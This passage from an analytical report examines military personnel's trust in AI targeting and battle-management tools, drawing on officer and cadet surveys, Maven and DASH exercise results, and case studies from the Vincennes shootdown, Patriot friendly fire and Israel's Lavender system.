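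Lushenko suggests that officers support such a system because they expect it to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. He also suspects social pressure. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast, he discusses the finding with Sparrow and Henschke and says that senior officers have learned to support technology they distrust because military leaders call it game-changing. If he is right, the survey overstates how willing these officers would be if they felt free to object.

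Kreps and colleagues ran a second experiment to explain the public's attitudes. Four beliefs seemed to matter: fear of missing out, a sense that benefits outweigh risks, confidence in AI's efficiency, and optimism about future safeguards. But the analysis concentrated on why people disliked AI that replaces human moderators on social media. The results for trust were also nearly identical to those for support, so these beliefs do not explain why one is higher than the other.

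Supporting a system without trusting it may be less puzzling than it sounds, because trust is a judgement about the machine, while support also depends on the alternatives. For example, a commander might expect an air-defence system to miss one incoming drone in ten and a tired gun crew to miss three in ten. The commander can reasonably support the system without trusting it to protect the base.

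A senior officer who approves a system without trusting it may protect people by insisting on more testing, limiting where units can use it and assigning enough staff to check its output. But the officer who approves a system rarely operates it. If a junior analyst hears about the approval but not the doubts, the analyst will reasonably assume that somebody senior found the software reliable, and will trust it too much.

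Distrust can also cause harm if operators are given no guidance along with it. Lushenko warns that some personnel may intervene so often that they lose the machine's benefits. An air-defence crew who had heard only that the commander disliked the system might override correct warnings. Knowing which targets the system tends to miss would have helped them more.

### Cadets

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers, and collected over 4,000 ratings. The cadets trusted AI more than the war college officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when these contributed most to the mission.

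The last result is worrying because lower precision in the survey meant more false positives, which in a strike could mean attacks on people who were not targets. Yet the West Point cadets were better than civilians at resisting wrong AI advice. These findings are compatible, since a person may accept an inaccurate system in principle and still notice when it mislabels the aircraft on the screen. The survey respondents and the cadets also came from different training programmes and answered different questions.

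Age may account for part of the gap between cadets and senior officers. In the survey by Kreps and colleagues, trust was 0.008 points lower on the five-point scale for each additional year of age. A 25-year age difference corresponds to 0.2 points, or 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, not counting any effect of rank, training or combat. Education is harder to interpret because more educated members of the public trusted AI more, while more educated officers trusted it less.

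Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow also studied cadets' attitudes to future war. Lushenko says in the podcast that the research shows cadets can be trained to trust and support AI that directs soldiers in battle about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. A survey of attitudes could only hint at this, and showing it would require comparing cadets before and after training. It is also unclear why an army would want this trust unless the cadets also became better at spotting errors. Sparrow argues that people who grew up with computers may be less critical of the technology because they are used to it.

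### Ground controllers and crewed aircraft

Evidence on attitudes to drones is older and comes from people more directly affected by the choice of aircraft. In work published in 2017 and 2019, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider studied US personnel who direct air support for ground troops, including joint terminal attack controllers, who guide aircraft on to targets. According to Lushenko's summary, these controllers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire, but the preference was weaker when the risk was lower.

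Drone operators disputed the findings. They had professional reasons to defend their aircraft, but they also knew more about what it could do. A controller who had rarely worked with a drone crew might underrate the drone. This would resemble algorithm aversion, except that a person flew the drone remotely and decided when to fire. The controllers preferred a pilot overhead to a remote one, which is different from preferring human judgement to a machine's.

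The study is still useful because it shows that willingness changes with the danger to one's own side. The experiments with Israeli personnel found a similar pattern for danger to civilians. A force that measured its operators' willingness during quiet surveillance flights could therefore badly misjudge what they would accept in a firefight.

### Officers outside the United States

Lushenko reports that Miron and colleagues (2025) studied senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. On his account, those officers judged AI by factors largely consistent with those in his own survey, whether the decisions were tactical, operational or strategic. That supports his view that standards carry over between levels. But two groups can weigh the same factors differently. British officers might value precision and human control, as the Americans in his survey do, and still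 refuse a system that the Americans would accept.

For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 students on Finland's general staff officer course between 2023 and 2025, 69 per cent of those they invited. The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as people stayed involved in decisions. Many said they could rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield if the system had been thoroughly tested and they understood how it worked, but others would not trust one yet.

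The officers in this survey agreed or disagreed with statements and could add comments. Because it was not a conjoint survey, it is harder to know how much they would give up to keep people involved. They were also told to assume that the law allowed each use and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed the concern about regulation that had mattered to the Americans.

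It is not entirely clear what the Finnish officers meant by human involvement. Turunen and Keinonen summarise it as a human on the loop, but in many comments officers said that people should always have the last word, which sounds more like a human in the loop. Some officers would let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to soldiers. A defence ministry could therefore adopt a weapon that has a human on the loop but that many of the officers would reject.

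Answers to one question, whether armies should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring, shifted during the study. In autumn 2025, most respondents wanted to use AI as widely as possible, arguing that limits would give adversaries an advantage. The courses contained different people, so the study cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. The war in Ukraine and the spread of chatbots are both plausible influences.

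The Finns' concern about Russia seems to conflict with the American survey, in which respondents' trust in a technology did not depend on whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted it. The difference between trust and support may explain this. A rival's use of AI is a reason to want it too, but not evidence that it works. One American officer even thought China's use of a technology could be a reason to trust it less, because China might also have developed countermeasures to it. In the 2023 experiment, however, officers who felt that other countries' adoption obliged the United States to follow also tended to trust AI more. This was only a correlation, and enthusiasm for AI could have produced both attitudes.

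Turunen and Keinonen cite a 2019 survey of cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy, who also wanted people involved in decisions. Lushenko describes the Australian work and research on South Korean soldiers as more descriptive than experimental.

There is even less evidence about the Chinese armed forces. None of these surveys included Chinese personnel. Horowitz and Kahn's Chinese sample consisted of civilians, whose views may differ from those of people with military training. Essays by Chinese officers could show which problems they discuss, but not how common a view is or how a radar crew would respond to an alert. An article warning that soldiers distrust AI might describe a real problem, or it might be an argument for more research funding. Very little evidence therefore supports claims that Chinese operators trust machines more, or less, than American operators do.

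### From stated to actual willingness

Lushenko presents his results as contradicting the view that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. Survey ratings cannot settle this, because an officer who distrusts autonomous systems may still approve whatever they recommend at the end of a twelve-hour shift. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and that trust may change as the technology develops.

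Time pressure is one reason behaviour may differ from the survey answers. Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues based *Trusting AI* (2023) on two years of observing targeting exercises by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. They argue that when two similarly equipped enemies are hunting each other, the one that completes the targeting process faster wins, so people are inclined to rely on the machine even if that adds risk. The nine features in Lushenko's profiles did not include the time available. An officer who rated shared control at 4 and full autonomy at 3 might choose full autonomy if enemy artillery were likely to fire first.

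People can also rely on a machine more than it deserves, as Holbrook and colleagues found with a robot that gave random advice, or less than it deserves. According to an article from the Australian Army Research Centre on the experiments with labelled video, most researchers assume people will give AI output at least some weight. The trainee gunners in those experiments may have given it none. Someone who says in a survey that they would welcome such labels might therefore ignore them in practice.

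In the West Point study, trust scores did not predict behaviour, even when both were measured in the same sitting. The war college surveys did not test behaviour. Researchers could add such a test cheaply by surveying officers a few weeks before a targeting exercise and comparing each officer's answers with the recommendations they later accepted.

Some of the gap between officers' answers and their behaviour would remain even if every officer answered sincerely, because the answers depend on facts that the survey supplied. Each profile stated how precise the system was and who regulated it, but a targeting screen may show neither. The officer who wanted better than 95 per cent accuracy for autonomous strikes can apply that standard only if someone has measured the system's accuracy where the unit is fighting.

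## Trials and exercises with human-machine teams

Exercises let trained crews use working software before lives depend on it. To find out whether a crew and its software do better together than either does alone, organisers need to score the crew, the software, and the two together on the same task. Civilian researchers have often collected all three scores, but published accounts of military trials usually give one or two, and most of their figures are about speed.

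### The civilian baseline

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that reported all three scores. Because the experiments used different tasks and scoring, it converts their results to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 would mean a loss of 2.3 points.

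People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

One team's experiments show both patterns with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, which means, in the notation of the theory section, that their r and w are further apart.

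The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. This produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. But the pattern is the same as in 2024, even though almost all the studies are different and the AI is newer.

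Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The 2024 review had found only three such experiments, too few to tell whether dividing the task helped. The correlation raises a doubt about the usual military arrangement, in which software makes a complete recommendation and a person approves it.

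The experiments show that adding a person is not a safeguard in itself. A person helps most when they are good at the task, which organisers can establish only by testing people without the software. These results don't justify letting software approve strikes, because the scores generally count all errors equally.

### Maven and the 18th Airborne Corps

The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practise the whole targeting process, from finding a possible target to firing at it, first in simulations and later with live rounds. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system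 sent a message to a rocket launcher.

In the best-known result, reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

This comparison is hard to interpret, partly because the Iraq cell faced a real enemy while the exercises used practice targets. Probasco studied how the Army and its contractors built the system, and her team relied mainly on interviews and on watching one exercise in June 2023. She gives no error rates for either cell. The corps's commander, General Erik Kurilla, judged the project by the efficiency of targeting, so the developers had a clear reason to make the process faster. A unit could meet that standard without counting how many wrong recommendations its soldiers caught.

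In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the corps. The figures do not include the analysts' accuracy when Maven's boxes were already on the picture. The civilian results give some reason for optimism, since people who are better than the software tend to gain from it, but the analysts would also need time to use their skill.

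Operators could have little time for each targeting decision. Army leaders hope that firing units will use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else for that hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention, or 36 seconds from each of two people.

Probasco does report one case in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Capable operators should do this, and having the developers on hand made it easier. But interviews can reveal only the failures that somebody noticed.

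The corps still runs Scarlet Dragon three times a year. In a recent round, a rocket artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while practising deployment from a transport aircraft. Maven is long past the experimental stage. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) notes the Pentagon's decision to make it a formal programme of record, and CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

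### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more numbers about a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The experiments test software for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and assign weapons during an air battle. The Air Force team responsible for modernising battle management leads them with the service's research laboratory and a training squadron in Las Vegas. In each sprint, companies and military programmers spend about two weeks building tools that battle managers try in simulated fights.

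In DASH 1, crews decided what to do with each unit or event on the map, such as striking or refuelling it. Edwards (2025) reports in *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* that crews first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new AI software. Everyone therefore had some practice before using the software, which could account for part of the improvement. Having half the crews start with the software would have avoided this problem. Officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* said that the software made errors about as often as people did.

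In DASH 2, crews chose weapons for targets that someone had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes final demonstrations that compared crews with and without the software on speed, quantity and quality. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports a general's comment that some of the software's plans were not viable.

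DASH 3 involved complete plans, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that British and Canadian personnel took part alongside Americans.

| Experiment | People without AI | With AI, or AI output | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (Breaking Defense) | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Software errors on a par with human errors |
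| DASH 2 (Breaking Defense, Department of War) | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Software accuracy on a par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3 (Henley) | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |

The published error figures compare people alone with software alone, although the experiments are supposed to be about teams. None of the figures describes the plans that crews finally chose with the software's help, so they would be the same whether crews corrected most of the software's bad plans or approved them all.

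The speed figures for DASH 2 and DASH 3 also leave out the time a person needs to check a plan. If a battle manager spent two minutes on each of the ten plans in DASH 2, the review would take 20 minutes, longer than a crew needed to write three plans from scratch. A crew would probably look only at the best few. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the tools ranked them. If crews check only the top-ranked options, the error rate among those options matters most, and an average over all 300 doesn't measure it.

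The mistakes were also easy to miss. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. To catch this, an operator has to know how the sensor works and whether it is cloudy. Some participants doubted that they knew enough about other services' equipment to make such checks. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of naval, space and cyber systems. Software can broaden an operator's options by suggesting unfamiliar weapons, but the operator will be worse at checking those suggestions than suggestions of familiar weapons.

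### How much does the 97 per cent mean?

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, gave several reasons to be cautious about treating the DASH 3 result as a strong case for deferring to the software. The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the systems they normally used. The people and the software received the same briefing material, about 20 pages long, but the people forgot some of it.

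The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the data and adjusted the spreadsheets so that its software could read them. In a war, somebody would have to do this again whenever the information changed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The comparison also uses the best of several tools but a general figure for the human participants. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew. DASH 3 was a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of error seen in DASH 2. The simulation did not fully include weather, and organisers announced some weather effects manually, such as a closed airfield, so a tool that ignored cloud might still have done well.

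If the 97 per cent held up in realistic conditions, human changes would often make the plans worse, judging by the civilian research. A battle manager who produces a valid plan about half the time has no obvious way to spot the three bad plans in every hundred. But checking a plan can be easier than writing one, so people may be able to contribute more than the 48 per cent suggests. The Air Force could test this by giving crews a mixture of good and bad plans and asking them only to judge which are which.

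Participants came to trust the software more as they used it. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she had started out sceptical but found some of the outputs to be "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That sounds like a reasonable judgement of an imperfect tool. It is hard to tell whether other participants' trust matched the quality of the tool they used, because that depends on how they responded to the weaker tools, and the published results cover mainly the best ones.

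### Chaining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the functions from the three sprints in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool suggested what to do about a target, another matched weapons to that action, and a third built the plan. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now complete five or six in that time. Data analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, and officials said only that the early trends were similar to previous results.

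Chaining tools together makes errors more likely and harder to trace. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right in about 73 per cent of cases. An operator who sees only the finished plan may not realise that the mistake was in the first step. Showing the result of each step would help, but it would reduce the time saved.

MASH asked airmen and Space Force personnel to look for faults in the software's reasoning, with the developers sitting behind them. This comes closer to testing oversight than timing a crew does. But the exercise was meant to improve the software, and people told to look for faults will probably find more than people trying to get through a queue. Judging how well they caught faults would also require knowing how many they missed.

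The official account of DASH 2 also gives no workload figures, although the Air Force's human-performance researchers collected workload data. After a later sprint, the laboratory's lead for the experiments said that a well-designed team could free up an operator's cognitive resources (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). As with the hours that Maven saves analysts, a unit could use that spare attention for closer checking or, as the captain's example suggests, for more tasks.

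### Measuring pilots' trust

A pilot aboard an aircraft flown by software is personally at risk if the software makes a mistake. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, tried to measure pilots' trust in this situation without relying on questionnaires. In early flights for its Air Combat Evolution programme, sensors recorded the physical responses of a pilot in the back seat of a jet trainer. A safety pilot in front carried out manoeuvres calculated by an algorithm, so that the AI seemed to be flying the aircraft to the pilot behind.

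These measurements can pick up unease that a pilot would not admit to, but they may not distinguish a pilot who is calm for good reason from one who has stopped paying attention. To measure calibrated trust, researchers would have to vary how well the algorithm flew, preferably without telling the pilot, and see whether the pilot's bodily responses changed with it.

The War Zone reports that in at least one DARPA test of an AI assistant in a fighter cockpit, the pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Whether this was algorithm aversion or good judgement depends on whether the software was safe. Either way, he was able to act on his doubts, but someone supervising a weapon that fires within seconds may not be able to.

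The Air Force now has more chances to study this. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that tests began in July 2026 on fighters that AI agents can fly. Because a pilot is on board, researchers could record when the pilot takes over and then replay the flight in a simulator to see whether the AI would have handled the situation.

### Soldiers with armed robots

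The US Army has collected the most detailed recordings of operators at work. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on data that researchers from the Army's weapons-development centre gathered from 114 soldiers at six events. The events ranged from a tabletop wargame to live firing, and the main systems were armed drones and a four-legged robot with a gun. During three weeks of mock battles, operators wore body cameras and commanders carried audio recorders. The researchers stayed with the soldiers for a month, from before their training until after the exercises.

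This approach can capture things that a questionnaire misses, such as an operator muttering that the drone is lost while telling the commander that all is well. Soldiers also filled in trust surveys before and after training and again after missions. Some survey questions were confusing or asked two things at once, and a statistical analysis suggested that the survey might not be a clear measure of trust.

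One live-fire event came close to a proper test of trust calibration. Eighteen soldiers, in three groups with different levels of success, used drones to drop training rounds on fixed targets. But the exercise ended early when all three drones broke. A robot also malfunctioned, and only four of six soldiers completed a practice round with it. Soldiers who had watched every drone fail had good reason to trust them less, whichever group they were in.

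The researchers also built a virtual version of the exercises, in which 26 soldiers used both weapons while the software recorded their performance and how much they relied on the equipment. It included errors that people and machines had made in the earlier events, so it came closer than the other trials to planting errors, with the advantage that these were real. Mezzacappa and colleagues, who were still analysing the recordings in 2025, describe the methods but do not report how often soldiers caught the errors.

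### What the Air Force says airmen need

The Air Force wants to move from tools that make suggestions to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. These measures are sensible, because an operator needs to know what an agent may do and who answers for it. But airmen could also become comfortable with an unreliable agent, especially if their superiors tell them that the service's plans depend on it.

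Some in the defence industry see human approval as a temporary stage. In *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026), Michael Hiatt of the counter-drone company Epirus describes people being in the loop at first and eventually only starting it. He says a crew facing a mass of drones has seconds to act and must already trust its weapon. He has a commercial interest in that trust, but he is right about the timing. A crew that cannot check a system during an attack has to know its failure rate beforehand, and exercises are the obvious place to learn it. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has likewise said that simulations and exercises will be key to trust between operators and drone wingmen.

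### Why speed does not show that people checked

Suppose a tool produces 100 plans, of which 97 are valid. One crew approves them all in an hour. Another takes three hours, rejects two of the three bad plans, and wrongly rejects five good ones. The first crew is faster and approves more valid plans (97 against 92), and the share of its approved plans that are valid is only slightly lower (97 against 99 per cent). But if only 70 of the tool's 100 plans are valid in unfamiliar conditions, the first crew will approve 30 bad plans, while the second will approve ten, provided it still catches two in three.

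Organisers can see this difference only by counting how many errors each crew catches. The published accounts of Scarlet Dragon and DASH do not mention planting errors. Waiting for errors to occur naturally would take too long. At 20 problems an hour and an error rate of 3 per cent, a crew that reviewed one plan per problem would need 50 hours to see 30 bad plans. If organisers planted errors so that one plan in ten was wrong, the crew would need only 15 hours. A crew that caught 24 of the 30 would have an estimated catch rate of 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

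Frequent planted errors would keep a crew unusually alert, so the result would be closer to its best performance than its normal one. Organisers could make the errors rarer in some runs to see how quickly the catch rate falls. The errors would also have to be subtle, such as a plan to use an infrared weapon in cloud, since almost anyone would reject a plan that sent a tank on an air mission.

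## Case reports from wars, 1988 to 2026

Organisers of an exercise can plant errors and count how many the crew catches, but in a war people usually discover that a recommendation was wrong only after acting on it, if at all. What outsiders learn depends on who kept records and who is willing to talk. Investigators of the USS Vincennes shootdown had tapes from the ship's equipment. For recent cases in Gaza and Iran, the public has mostly anonymous accounts, and officials have mostly issued denials or said nothing. The older cases involve automated air defence rather than machine learning, but those crews also had to decide when to believe the equipment.

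### The Vincennes: correct data and a false report

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's military. About seven minutes later Captain Rogers decided to fire, and the ship's missiles killed nearly 300 people.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

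| | What the ship's equipment recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, above 13,000 feet at the time of firing | Descending rapidly towards the ship |
| Transponder code | One code throughout, plus a single early reading of another | A code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Course | Inside the civilian air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Off its route and moving to attack |

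The fighter label came from that single early reading. A transponder answers a radio query with a code, and the sailor identifying aircraft received a code linked to Iranian F-14s. His equipment did not follow a selected aircraft automatically, so he may have queried the airfield by mistake and picked up a military aircraft there. One officer suggested the contact might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room questioned the label.

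Another sailor then announced repeatedly that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Medical experts whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress misperceives information that does not fit what they expect. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the warning on without checking the console in front of him. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers's own display was showing the gunboats, and he had less than a minute to make the final decision.

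The inquiry only partly supports Kahn and colleagues' account, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by the combat system. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that the sensor data were accurate, but that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. That still required human judgement. The crew therefore had no "civilian" identification from the system to reject. They relied too much on one misleading reading from the equipment, overlooked a correct one, and believed each other. This looks more like a loss of capability under stress than algorithm aversion. Fogarty saw it this way too, writing in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

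It is less clear that a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought that unlikely. He added that without the fighter label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the crew would probably have acted the same way. Ships had standing instructions to assume that every aircraft coming from Iran was an enemy, and Crist ordered a correction. If Crowe was right, a default that commanders had chosen in advance may have mattered more than the sailor's mistake.

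Both men also found weaknesses in how the ship presented and checked information. Crowe wanted the large shared screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so senior officers would not have to look back and forth between displays. Crist noted that Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and left a less experienced one in the usual post, which removed a second check. The crew of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. But the Sides was not one of the two ships fighting the gunboats.

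The case also shows that early reports can be wrong. Crowe first told the public that the airliner was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty contradicted all three claims. The inquiry had a conflict of interest because the department was investigating itself, and it found no culpable conduct aboard the ship. Its account of what the equipment showed is still credible, because the tapes did not match what the department's own crew had said.

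### The Patriot shootdowns: wrong labels, quickly approved

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people. In a third friendly-fire incident, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site, so that incident is not evidence of how much Patriot crews trusted their screens.

An operator could in principle check a classification against the target's speed, position, electronic emissions and response to a friend-or-foe query. But Army guidance warned that once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile, there was very little time to decide. In at least some of the incidents, a person approved the engagement.

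A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board thought the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were badly suited to the mission. Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. A later researcher called the result automation bias, and another concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

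Those judgements are plausible, but they are inferences from two fatal errors and from what the Army wrote and taught. No one has published how often crews rejected a wrong label or approved a right one. It is also hard to judge how far crews should have trusted an alarm. Suppose friendly aircraft pass a battery 10,000 times while the enemy fires ten missiles. If the software catches every missile and mislabels only one friendly flight in 1,000, it will raise 20 alarms, and half of them will be false. A crew that knew only the 99.9 per cent accuracy on friendly flights would trust each alarm far too much, and drills that contained mostly enemy missiles would not correct that mistake.

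Even a crew that knew the odds might have fired, because a 50 per cent chance that the target was hostile might seem enough if ignoring a real alarm could kill everyone at the battery. The clearest failure was therefore in how the Army prepared for the mission. It deployed crews where many friendly aircraft were flying, with software, displays and training that did little to help them tell those aircraft from missiles.

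### Lavender: 20 seconds or five hours

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. According to an excerpt in Longreads (2024), early in the Gaza war the Israeli army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the machine had chosen a person or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

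Fortune (2024) repeated the report's figures of 37,000 names and 90 per cent accuracy, but could not verify its sources. Ynetnews reports that the accuracy figure came from an intelligence unit, which checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions before the army approved the system for extensive use.

One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If one name in ten was wrong, Lavender had misidentified about 3,700 people. Checking the target's sex would remove the women among them but not the men. These totals assume that the sample was representative and that every name reached an approver. Nobody has published how many of the names led to strikes.

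The Israeli army, or IDF, rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine every target independently and that commanders had to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

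A Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished in December 2024 does not completely fit either account. It relies on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

| | Sources in +972 | Israeli army | Sources in the Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Marks people as targets | Cross-references intelligence | Scores how likely a person is to be a militant |
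| Time for each target | About 20 seconds, from one source | No figure | Three minutes to five hours |
| Check before a strike | Often only the target's sex | Independent examination by an analyst | Two pieces of human intelligence, later one, and sometimes only the target's sex or nothing |

Three people told the Post about the scores, which contradicts the army's description of a plain database. A person's score could rise for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or for often changing phone numbers, which an innocent person might also do. The shortest vetting time the Post reports is nine times as long as the one in +972. But the Post also supports the more serious claim that some targets were hardly checked. One intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers in the army's Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. The accounts may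 describe different units or different weeks of the war.

In a footnote to the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation and conclude that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. That conclusion is too strong, because in some cases soldiers checked only the target's sex or checked nothing at all. Kahn and colleagues also think the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted as part of the rules of engagement. This is an inference, since the Post describes commanders loosening the rules on corroboration and civilian deaths but does not report what Lavender score they required or say that the required score drove the outcome.

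The inference is plausible, though, and would change what kind of failure this was. Suppose that 10,000 people score above 90 and 4 per cent of them are wrongly marked, while 37,000 score above 70 and 10 per cent are wrongly marked. A commander who lowers the cutoff from 90 to 70 increases the number of wrong names from 400 to 3,700 before any operator reviews the list. Operators who then approve it may know the error rate and be carrying out a decision to accept it, rather than overestimating the list's accuracy. In that case, better training in how AI fails would not help much.

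The commanders also had some choice about how long each check took. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the centre that produced targets. If 100 of them were on duty at any moment, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names and finished in a little over 15 days. This estimate is generous, because many of them also had to vet recommendations from the Gospel, a related system that found buildings and other sites. Still, a shortage of staff alone does not explain a 20-second check. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure to provide more targets.

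Some of the harm did not depend on mistaken identity. A former legal adviser told the Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, said that in the Gaza war the army accepted about 15 for a low-level militant. The army says its assessments follow the law of war. If the testimony is right, Lavender would still have led to many civilian deaths even with perfect accuracy, because people had decided to accept them.

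Other failures in the Post's account concern capability. An analyst could click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so they could hardly adjust their trust accordingly. In one unit, analysts estimated how many people remained in a district by counting mobile phones. The display turned green if a building's estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, and a commander then decided whether to bomb. One soldier saw that the method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died, but the Post does not report that anyone changed the formula.

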